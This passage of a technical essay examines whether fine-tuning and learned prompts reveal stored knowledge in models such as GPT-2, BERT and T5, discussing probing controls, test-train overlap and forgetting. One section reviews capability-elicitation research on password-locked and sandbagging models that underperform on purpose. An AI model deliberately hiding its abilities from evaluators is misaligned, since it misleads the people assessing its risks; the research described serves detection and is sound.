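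The blogger nost doubts that it matters much whether the weights stay frozen, though purists might object that full fine-tuning can create new abilities. Adjusting only the bias terms works about as well, so nost thinks training mostly makes patterns the model already recognised more or less prominent. This is more plausible for skills such as comparing sentences than for facts. If GPT-2 never learned the capital of Bhutan, making existing patterns more prominent cannot reveal it, but a training example can state it.

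The blogger nost cites *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, as evidence that prompting hides much of what a model can do. The paper compares prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and BERT-Large 69.0, although GPT-3 is about 500 times larger. On WiC, a task where the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, while BERT-Large scored 69.6%. The blogger argues that either GPT-3 could do far more than its answers showed, or making a model 500 times larger had hardly helped.

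The comparison is uneven, because the researchers trained BERT-Large on 125,000 examples and gave GPT-3 only 32 for each task. nost replies that the gap was often much smaller, and that BERT can manage with 10 to 100 examples if the experimenter tries hard enough. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) offers some support for this. ALBERT, another small relative of BERT, trained on 32 examples per task, performed about as well as the largest GPT-3 and beat a GPT-3 of similar size to itself by 18 points. However, Liu and colleagues object that this result relied on many more labelled examples for choosing the training settings.

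WiC is a poor example for nost's argument. The blogger blames GPT-3's failure there on a bad prompt, but the GPT-3 team reports trying several wordings without success. When Liu and colleagues repeated the ALBERT experiment with only 32 examples for training and 32 for choosing settings, ALBERT scored 51.8% on WiC, which is also close to chance. So training on a few examples didn't bring out the ability either. Much of BERT-Large's success, at 69.6%, is probably due to its much larger training set.

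A fairer comparison is between a prompted model and a fine-tuned version of the same model. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) made this comparison with DeBERTa, a model of BERT's type with 1.5 billion weights. With one example in its prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, and fine-tuning on the full training sets raised this by more than 20 points. Prompting clearly didn't show what the model could achieve with training, but the full training sets contain thousands of examples, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was ability that DeBERTa already had.

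In November 2021, the blogger nost corrected an earlier claim that "no one knows" what GPT-3 was really capable of, noting that Liu and colleagues had already published a form of ecological evaluation for GPT models. Using it, they found that GPT-2 matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. At the time, nost knew of no comparable result for a model as large as GPT-3.

### Training the prompt and leaving the weights alone

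Liu and colleagues' method, P-tuning, finds a learned prompt by training. It keeps the stored list of numbers that GPT-2 looks up for the subject of the fact, say France, but replaces those for the other words with lists that training can adjust freely. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues put three of these lists before the subject and three after it:

$$v_1,\; v_2,\; v_3,\; e(\text{France}),\; v_4,\; v_5,\; v_6 \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Paris}$$

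Here *e*(France) is the stored list for France, and *v*₁ to *v*₆ are the learned ones. They don't have to correspond to any words, so there may be no way to write the resulting prompt in English. Training looks for the values that make the right answers most probable:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{(x,\,y)} -\log p\bigl(y \mid v_1, v_2, v_3, e(x), v_4, v_5, v_6\bigr)$$

The sum runs over a set of training facts with subject *x* and answer *y*. For each fact, the computer works backwards through the layers of GPT-2 to find how a small change in each *v* would affect the probability of *y*, then changes the *v*s but not the weights. In practice, Liu and colleagues had a small additional network produce the six lists together, because lists trained separately tended to settle on poor solutions. After training, one can discard the additional network and keep the lists.

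Liu and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 facts from LAMA, training on a separate set of facts from the same source. They also fully fine-tuned the models, except MegatronLM, which has 11 billion weights and was too large. They did this in two ways, giving the models either the subject alone or the subject in LAMA's hand-written template. The table shows how often each model ranked the right answer first.

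| Model | Hand-written prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with hand-written prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 20.3% | 41.9% | 38.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.8% | 44.9% | 46.5% | 54.4% |
| BERT-large | 33.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 54.6% |
| MegatronLM | 23.1% | – | – | 64.2% |

With a learned prompt, GPT-2 XL got about 9,000 more facts right than with the hand-written ones, with its weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models contain much more knowledge of the world than people had believed. The test facts were not in the training set, so the prompt can't simply have stored the answers. But it can steer GPT-2 towards answers that were common among the training facts, which could also help a model that had stored no facts. A control, such as the same training on a model with random weights, is needed to find out how many of the extra 9,000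 answers GPT-2 really recalled.

The differences between models are harder to explain in this way. With hand-written prompts, GPT-2 XL scored only 2.5 points higher than GPT-2 medium, and MegatronLM only 0.3 points higher than GPT-2 XL. With learned prompts, the differences were 7.9 and 9.8 points. All three models could have picked up the common answers, so the larger ones probably had more facts stored. They may also have been better at using a learned prompt, which is made of lists of numbers that are longer in a larger model. Either way, the benefit of size barely showed with hand-written prompts, whereas most people expected prompting to exaggerate it.

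GPT-2 did better with a learned prompt than with full fine-tuning, which is surprising because full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models forget some of their facts. BERT-large did about equally well with either method.

### What a task head can miss

P-tuning keeps the language model head, so GPT-2 can still output any token in its vocabulary. A task head shows only whether the model distinguishes between the labels that someone chose. A head trained to sort statements into true and false might show that GPT-2 separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Lyon is the capital of France", but it can't show whether GPT-2 would produce "Paris" without being given the name. A task head can output a name only if the experimenter includes it among the labels and trains the head on examples of it.

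The head may also separate the labels using a shortcut, such as how often texts mention a city and a country together. Choosing false statements about places that are often mentioned together, such as "Paris is the largest port in France", would make this shortcut less useful.

Even when the head is right for the right reason, it could show only that GPT-2 encodes the fact, not that GPT-2 can produce it in a sentence. The head's 3,202 parameters are new, and GPT-2 doesn't use them when it generates text.

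A task head's failure is at least as hard to interpret as its success. The head may have had too few examples, the information may lie in an earlier layer, or the head and the trunk may have learned poorly together. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 medium on seven SuperGLUE tasks, once with a new task head and once with the original language model head and a hand-written prompt that turned each task into filling a gap. The model averaged 63.1 with the new head and 74.9 with the prompt. The model and the training sets were the same, so the result with the new head understated what GPT-2 could learn to do by nearly 12 points.

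The difference between GPT-2's sizes also nearly disappeared with the new head. The smallest GPT-2 scored 63.0, practically the same as GPT-2 medium, which is about three times larger. With the prompt, the smallest scored 70.2, nearly five points less than medium. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because a new head starts with random numbers. The first corrections it sends back to the trunk are therefore almost random and can damage what the trunk had learned.

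When Radford and colleagues released GPT-2, they wrote that it was not clear "where the ceiling is with finetuning". They weren't sure that its size and training data could make up for reading text in only one direction, when BERT reads in both. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-2 medium with a new head scored 9.4 points below BERT-large, which seemed to justify the doubt. But when both models kept their original heads and used a prompt, GPT-2 medium scored 1.8 points higher than BERT-large. The ceiling therefore depended on the fine-tuning method as well as on GPT-2, and a better method might raise it again.

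### How evaluators use fine-tuning now

In 2025 and 2026, evaluators use fine-tuning for much the same reason as nost did, to find abilities that a model's ordinary answers don't show. They mostly want to know whether a model could do something dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods, which are prompting a version of the model that has learned to help with any request and fine-tuning the model on the particular task that worries the evaluators. The fine-tuning may adjust any part of the model, or only a learned prompt.

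To test such methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. They report that fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer both worked reasonably well, but directly editing the model's hidden states was ineffective.

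These experiments measure what share of a known ability each method recovers, which one needs to know before treating a failure as evidence that the ability is absent. The results may be too encouraging, because a short training run installed the password lock, and another short run may remove it more easily than it could bring out a fact that the model had always struggled to recall.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach to models that underperform on purpose, and notes that a few correct demonstrations can be enough. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) lists the drawbacks of fine-tuning: it changes the weights, needs labelled answers and reveals little about where in the model the obstacle lies. The paper reports that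 a carefully chosen edit to the hidden states matched fine-tuning on password-locked models, and that two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the edit.

Sometimes a short training run seems only to connect an existing ability to the output. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports that a base model, one trained only to predict text, could already approximate the scores an outside judge would give its answers. The paper therefore treats judging quality as largely a "readout problem", a term that also describes well what a task head is for.

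Evaluators still need to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a model learns in training, counting only what also applies to new examples. *Bits That Count*, which uses this measure, found that a few bits of information from a single example could bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability, and that the pattern was different when training taught a new one.

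The idea suits factual questions well. Teaching a model to answer with a date in a particular format might take a few bits. Specifying one of 365 possible birthdays takes about 8.5 bits, so a hundred unrelated birthdays take about 850. If a model learned only ten bits in training and then got a hundred birthdays right, it must have stored nearly all of them beforehand.

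## How much of a fine-tuned score comes from the training examples?

Suppose we fine-tune GPT-2 on a thousand products and their manufacturers, and it then names Chevrolet as the maker of the Chevrolet Impala. It may have learned this fact from WebText, and fine-tuning may only have taught it that the answer should be a company. But fine-tuning may also have taught it that a product's name often begins with the manufacturer's, in which case it could answer correctly even if the Impala never appeared in WebText.

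A score after training therefore mixes what the trunk had stored, what the examples taught about the task, and what they taught about likely answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that testing on new facts does not remove the last of these. Learning that Dante was born in Florence gives no information about where John Donne was born, but the examples can still teach which birthplaces are likely.

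### Predicting facts without a language model

Zhong and colleagues took up to 1,000 training facts for each of LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations, none of them in the test, and built two predictors that don't use a language model. The simpler one ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer in the training facts. It gets 17.3% of the test right because some relations have one answer that applies to most of their facts. For example, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the facts about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages.

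The other predictor is a naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name. For each possible answer *o* to a relation *r*, it multiplies how common the answer is by how strongly each word *w*ᵢ of the name goes with that answer in the training facts:

$$\text{score}(o) = P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(w_i \mid o)$$

It then picks the answer with the highest score and gets 24.6% right, slightly more than the 22.8% GPT-2 XL gets with hand-written prompts on a similar set of facts.

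| Relation | Commonest answer | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 relations | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Capitals (the two one-to-one relations) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 59.6% |

The classifier gets the Chevrolet Impala right because it learns that Chevrolet makes products with "Chevrolet" in their names. It also learns that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. BERT could guess from names without such training, but the training facts alone are enough to teach a classifier to do so.

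### Training a model that has read nothing

These patterns matter only if a learned prompt can pick them up. To test whether it can, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for BERT-base after replacing all its weights with random numbers. This model retains nothing from pretraining, so its right answers must come from the training facts or from luck. In a second control, they randomised only the lists of numbers that represent tokens and kept the trained layers. They also fully fine-tuned both versions to see how much a more flexible method could learn.

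The figures for the random versions below are averages calculated from the results for each relation.

| Model | Learned prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights random | 17% | 21% |
| BERT, only the token lists random | 20% | 26% |
| BERT, pretrained | 48.6% | – |

The pretrained BERT scores 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 17.5 percentage points more with the learned prompt. When all the weights were random, nearly all the correct answers came from repeating the relation's most common answer.

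The same thing happened with the pretrained BERT. With the hand-written prompt for continents, it placed the mountain Snowdon in "Wales", which is true, though Wales is not a continent. With the learned prompt, it placed Snowdon in Antarctica. Even choosing a prompt made of ordinary words can have this effect. An earlier method, which used training facts to choose among paraphrases, changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a". BERT then answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people in the test instead of 9.5%, although only 27.3% of them were bishops.

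Zhong and colleagues then split the test into easy facts, which the naive Bayes classifier or either of the fine-tuned random models predicted, and hard facts, which none of them predicted.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Learned | 75.6% | 33.0% |

By a rough calculation, about three-fifths of the learned prompt's improvement came from the easy facts, which make up less than a third of the test. The rise of nearly nine points on the hard facts is much better evidence that the prompt retrieved something BERT had stored. It isn't conclusive, because a better method might find patterns in the training facts that predict some of the hard ones too.

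### What this means for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL rose from 22.8% to 54.4% when Liu and colleagues gave it a learned prompt. They collected training facts by the same earlier procedure, and say the answers in their training set have only a slightly different distribution from those in the test. They report no control with random weights. Zhong and colleagues repeat their own control in an appendix on a larger BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, but not on GPT-2, so these two papers don't show how much of the 31.6-point rise came from the training facts.

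With random weights, the other models scored between 16.9% and 21.4%, whether the researchers trained a prompt or the whole model. If GPT-2 XL with random weights also scored about 20%, the training examples would not explain about 34 points of its 54.4%. That is well above the 22.8% it scored with hand-written prompts, so at least part of the rise from 22.8% probably reflects stored facts.

But 34 points isn't a safe minimum, because a pretrained model can learn more from the same examples than a random one can. GPT-2 XL presumably already associates "Jean" with France, so a few examples might be enough to make it guess nationalities from first names. A random model would have to learn every name separately.

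The comparison between sizes looks a little more reliable. With random weights, the larger BERT did slightly worse than the smaller one (19.3% against 19.9%), so a bigger network isn't automatically better at using the training facts. This makes it more likely that GPT-2 XL beat GPT-2 medium because it had stored more facts.

The training examples contribute least to scores on capitals. A BERT with random weights got no capitals right, and the pretrained BERT did worse with the learned prompt (59.6%) than with the hand-written one (68.0%). If GPT-2 names Paris after training on other countries' capitals, it almost certainly didn't get the answer from the examples.

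### Test questions that repeat the training questions

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions raises the same problem. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models, to answer closed-book questions. They trained all the weights on tens of thousands of questions with their answers, and meant the scores to show how much knowledge the models had stored. These are the exact-match scores:

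| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 25.9% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| 770 million | 28.5% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.4% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| 11 billion | 32.6% | 37.2% | 50.1% |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8% | 40.8% | 60.5% |

In the extra training, the model filled in missing names and dates in sentences from Wikipedia. The smallest T5 has about a seventh as many weights as GPT-2 XL but scored six times as high on Natural Questions, where GPT-2 XL scored 4.1%.

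Exact-match scoring understates T5's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Others used different wording, such as a fuller version of an actress's name, or were correct answers missing from the answer key. Some questions had no definite answer without a date. Correcting for these problems raised the score on Natural Questions to 57.8%.

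However, many of the test questions were hardly new to T5. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, had annotators compare 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and 63.6% had an answer that occurred there. One test question asks "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and a training question asks "who played pink in the movie the wall". (It was Bob Geldof.)

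Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. These included BART, a smaller model that they fine-tuned, and a lookup system that just finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| Test questions | Share of test | T5, 11 billion | BART | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a training question | 32.5% | 77.2% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Repeat only an answer | 31% | 22.2% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
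| Repeat neither | 36% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 36.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% |

About 70% of T5's correct answers were to questions that repeated a training question. BART scored no higher overall than the lookup system, and it almost never gave a correct answer that it hadn't seen in training. Its score of 26.5% is therefore a very poor measure of the facts it had stored before fine-tuning.

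T5's 9.4% is probably too low an estimate, though. Questions with new answers tend to be harder, because common answers such as countries usually turn up in the training set. A system that searched Wikipedia also did worse on them, losing a third of its accuracy (from 51.4% to 34.5%). T5 lost about three-quarters, so difficulty explains some of its fall but probably not most of it. T5 may also have known the answers to many of the repeated questions before fine-tuning.

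Roberts and colleagues observed that T5's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred training steps. T5 could have seen each question dozens of times by then, because each step processed 196,608 tokens and the training set has only about 79,000 short questions. The early plateau therefore doesn't show that T5 needed only to learn the format.

### Arbitrary labels as a control

Researchers who study grammar in language models had met this problem earlier. A probe might identify nouns and verbs well because the hidden states mark them, or because the probe itself has learned which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure the second possibility directly. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag out of the usual 45, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind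 of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

A linear probe on ELMo's hidden states got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 numbers got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its extra layer to 10 numbers raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

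Selectivity is still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for judging probes. But it doesn't carry over directly to facts. A probe can memorise an arbitrary tag for "cat" because the word appears in both the training and the test sentences. If every test fact has a new subject, arbitrary answers are impossible to predict, so the control will score at chance however much of the score on real answers comes from the training examples.

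The choice of control can change the result a lot. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. The same probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%, which suggests that the hidden states contributed 53 percentage points. But a classifier that saw only which words the descriptions contained got 54.6%, so the hidden states may have added only nine. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, accordingly uses controls that must score at chance to check that the experiment works, and relies on baselines that could carry real information. The naive Bayes classifier is a baseline of this kind for LAMA.

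*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) comes closest to providing a missing control for GPT-2. It tested the smallest GPT-2 on grammar, comparing a learned prompt with a linear probe on both real and arbitrary tags, and repeated everything with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Arbitrary tags, GPT-2 | Arbitrary tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
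| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Always giving the most common real tag would score 12.6%, so the learned prompt extracted almost nothing from the random model. It looks much more trustworthy than the linear probe by that control, but less trustworthy by selectivity, where it scores 19.8 against the probe's 40.8.

The arbitrary tags explain the disagreement. The same learned prompt got 74.5% of them right on the pretrained GPT-2 and 7.7% on the random one, although neither model can have known them beforehand. Pretraining had made GPT-2 much better at learning from the examples. Controls with random weights can therefore badly underestimate how much a pretrained model learned from the examples, so the estimate of 20% for GPT-2 XL on LAMA may also be too low.

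### Should we subtract the control's score?

Subtraction excludes facts that a model could have guessed, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne, even though the model may have stored some of them.

Total scores also don't show which facts the model got right. Suppose a baseline that sees only names gets 25 of 100 facts right, and GPT-2 gets 55 right after training, a difference of 30. If GPT-2's right answers include all 25 of the baseline's, it got 30 facts right that the baseline missed. If they include only 10 of them, it got 45 right that the baseline missed. In both cases, GPT-2 might also know some or all of the facts that both got right.

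Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a partial solution. They train one probe on the baseline information *B* alone and another on *B* together with the hidden state *h*, then take the difference:

$$\text{added by } h = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The zeros stand in for the missing hidden state. With this method, a hidden state isn't penalized for lacking information the baseline already supplies. In RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing indicated that only the information available from the word itself had faded, while information derived from context lasted much longer.

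For LAMA, *B* could be the words in the subject's name. The result would show how much GPT-2's hidden states add to the name, which is more useful to know than the difference between two total scores. But GPT-2 would still get no credit for the manufacturer of the Porsche Cayenne, whether or not it had stored that fact, because the name contains the answer. To test whether it has stored a fact, we need questions for which guessing and knowing lead to different answers. LAMA has one about the SNES-CD, which it lists as a Sony product although the name refers to a Nintendo console. With the learned prompt, BERT answered IBM, the most common manufacturer in the training facts.

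### Designing a fairer test

Testing a model without fine-tuning it avoids the problem. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) ranks a true statement against false alternatives by the probability the model gives each, which works for both GPT-2 and BERT. However, this method can't reveal facts that a model would produce only after fine-tuning.

Another option is to change so little that the examples can't supply the answers, as with training only ten weights. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time and was right half the time. They then fitted a single number, the threshold between yes and no, and always tested it on a type of argument they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose to 81%, so the model must already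 have been distinguishing valid from invalid conclusions.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the right answers from the training signal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, but assigned the rewards at random. In one experiment, they also replaced the maths questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised a model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

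Because the rewards were random, the model can't have learned from them which answers were right. Picking the best of 32 runs adds at most five bits of that information, far too little to teach arithmetic. A bigger limitation is that most runs gained much less than the best one, so a failure to raise a model's score would be weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Mao and colleagues also didn't test factual recall, but if random rewards raised GPT-2's score on capitals, the rise would be hard to explain without stored facts.

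When researchers do train on right answers, they can design the control around the most likely shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that might succeed just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes from. One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. The real probes are judged by how far they beat this control.

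For GPT-2 XL, the most likely shortcuts are guessing common answers and using names that reveal the answer. A good test would keep the training and test answers separate, for example by training on African capitals and testing on European ones. It would also need a control that learns from examples as well as GPT-2 XL does, which a random model does not. The obvious control is GPT-2 XL itself, tested on facts it cannot have read, such as the makers of products launched after 2017, when its training text ends. If a learned prompt got 50% of the older products right and 35% of equally guessable newer ones, the 15-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much the stored facts added.

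## Does fine-tuning change what the model knows, or only what it shows?

A fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 differs from the model OpenAI released, so testing the copy shows what the original knows only if we know what fine-tuning did to the facts inside it. Fine-tuning might have erased some facts, added others, or left the facts in place but changed how readily the model produces them.

It is hard to tell from the model's answers whether fine-tuning has changed its knowledge or only its output. If a copy fine-tuned on film reviews continues "The capital of France is" with an opinion about a film, it may have lost the fact, or it may still have the fact but now write about films whatever the prompt.

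### Forgetting

Neural networks often get worse at an old task while they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the two tasks share weights, while the penalty during fine-tuning depends only on the new examples. A small training step of size η changes the penalty on the old task by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

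Each gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast that penalty rises as each weight increases. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, training on film reviews also improves the predictions about capitals. If they point in opposite directions, every step that improves the predictions about films makes those about capitals worse, and further training on film reviews won't correct them.

Fine-tuning does seem to damage factual knowledge. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020) tested every layer of BERT for facts before and after fine-tuning. BERT lost some facts, and how many depended on the new task. Models trained to rank documents lost the fewest.

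Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They then trained linear probes on several layers to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The accuracies after fine-tuning are calculated from the published differences.

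| Layer | Original BERT | After training on 7,000 pairs | After training on all 364,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| 7 | 75.9% | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| 11 | 82.4% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| 12 | 83.2% | 77.5% | 54.1% |

The larger training set did much more damage, but only because it meant more training steps. When Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same number of steps for both sets, the last layer scored about 73% either way. Wallat and colleagues, however, report that the size of the training set did not affect how many facts BERT lost, so facts may be lost differently from information about word order.

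When a probe's accuracy falls after fine-tuning, the information may have moved rather than disappeared. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of probe in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. One read only the first token's hidden state, which their task head used, and the other read the average over all tokens. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, first-token probes in its upper layers were 5.4 percentage points better at detecting swapped words, while probes on the average improved by only 1.7 points. RoBERTa had apparently gathered information at the first token that was already present elsewhere.

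Training on film reviews lowered accuracy by 7.2 points at the first token and 4.9 points on the average, so movement between tokens explains only part of that fall. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rest of the information was lost or was in a form a linear probe can't read. It might also be in another layer. According to Mehrafarin and colleagues, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani et al., 2021) found that fine-tuning shifts most linguistic knowledge into the lower layers and leaves the upper ones for the new task.

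Fine-tuning can harm the language model head's performance more easily than a probe's. If it rotated all the final hidden states in the same way, a newly trained probe would do as well as before, because it could learn the new directions, but the old head would produce nonsense. Mosbach and colleagues saw a milder effect when they attached the original heads to fine-tuned copies of BERT and RoBERTa and found that the models had become worse at predicting missing words. They traced the damage to the last layers by putting the original layers back, starting from the top. The lower layers had evidently kept much of what the head needed.

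### Wrappers

To find out what fine-tuning does to an ability, it helps to know exactly which abilities the model had beforehand. Jain, Kirk and colleagues therefore trained small models to count letters in strings in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a model a lot on counting *a*'s and very little on counting *b*'s, then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*.

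The model seems to have learned the easy solution, which is to count the *a*'s and add one. It gave wrong answers for strings that broke the pattern, and it became much worse at reporting the number of *a*'s.

The fine-tuned model could still count *a*'s internally. When the fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons (single units within the layers) restored correct answers about *a*'s. A linear probe could also read the number of *a*'s from the hidden states. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small, localised change that transforms the output of an old ability and leaves the ability intact. Larger training steps sometimes did more than add a wrapper, and the probes then found less information about the number of *a*'s.

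The old behaviour also came back with further training on the original task. Models that had been trained to count both letters recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with hardly any training on *b*'s took about 3,000, so the surviving ability gave it only a modest head start over a model that had never learned to count *a*'s, which took 4,500.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. One of these models put twists in only 12% of its stories after fine-tuning, but 300 steps of retraining raised this to 81%. A model that had never seen a twist also started at 12% and needed 3,000 steps to reach the same level. All but one of the percentages in their table are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, but most of the other fine-tuned versions also recovered quickly.

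GPT-2 also seems to reuse what it learned in pretraining when it learns a new task. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on a text version of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt gave numbers for motion and colour, specified which one to attend to, and required a choice of left or right. A GPT-2 with random starting weights needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained one to do equally well.

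Lin then switched off attention heads one at a time. These heads are the parts of a layer that mix information between tokens. The fine-tuned copy depended most on heads in its later layers, while the GPT-2 trained from scratch depended on heads in its first layer. Lin thinks the heads that the fine-tuned copy relied on had developed for general language use before fine-tuning. The comparison covers one task and is largely qualitative, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on mechanisms the model already has.

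### Spurious forgetting

Counting letters and writing plot twists are skills, but a model might lose facts more easily. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so that it could not have learned the facts anywhere else. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?", and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

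Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so few steps could erase facts about 100,000 people. To check, they took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts, accuracy on the second half should have been close to zero. It was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of training.

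This is convincing because the answers were hard to guess, and one invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. Nearly all the facts must have survived, and Zheng and colleagues call the apparent loss spurious forgetting. The model may really have lost the remaining 4%.

They sum up their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where alignment is the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task. Multiplication would fit their results better than addition, because the model had nearly all the knowledge and still scored about 10%.

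In the first 150 steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, although both tasks had the same format. The changes that mattered most were in the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that didn't use the old data reached at most 22%.

A later paper, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), proposes that fine-tuning usually secures only the first few tokens of an answer. A small disturbance to those tokens could then ruin the answer even if the model still stores the fact, and a little retraining could restore the answer.

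### Can fine-tuning add facts?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, since a large enough model will memorise almost any list of questions and answers if trained for long enough. But this is slow, and it can make the model worse at recalling facts it already had.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first established which facts were new to their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time, which gave 170 answers per question. They sorted the facts into four categories and fine-tuned the model only on those in the lowest, "Unknown". The last two columns show how it did on test questions outside its training set, first when training stopped at the best point and then after 50 passes through the examples.

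| Category | Right answers before fine-tuning | Share of all questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with every prompt | 24% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples right | 17% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
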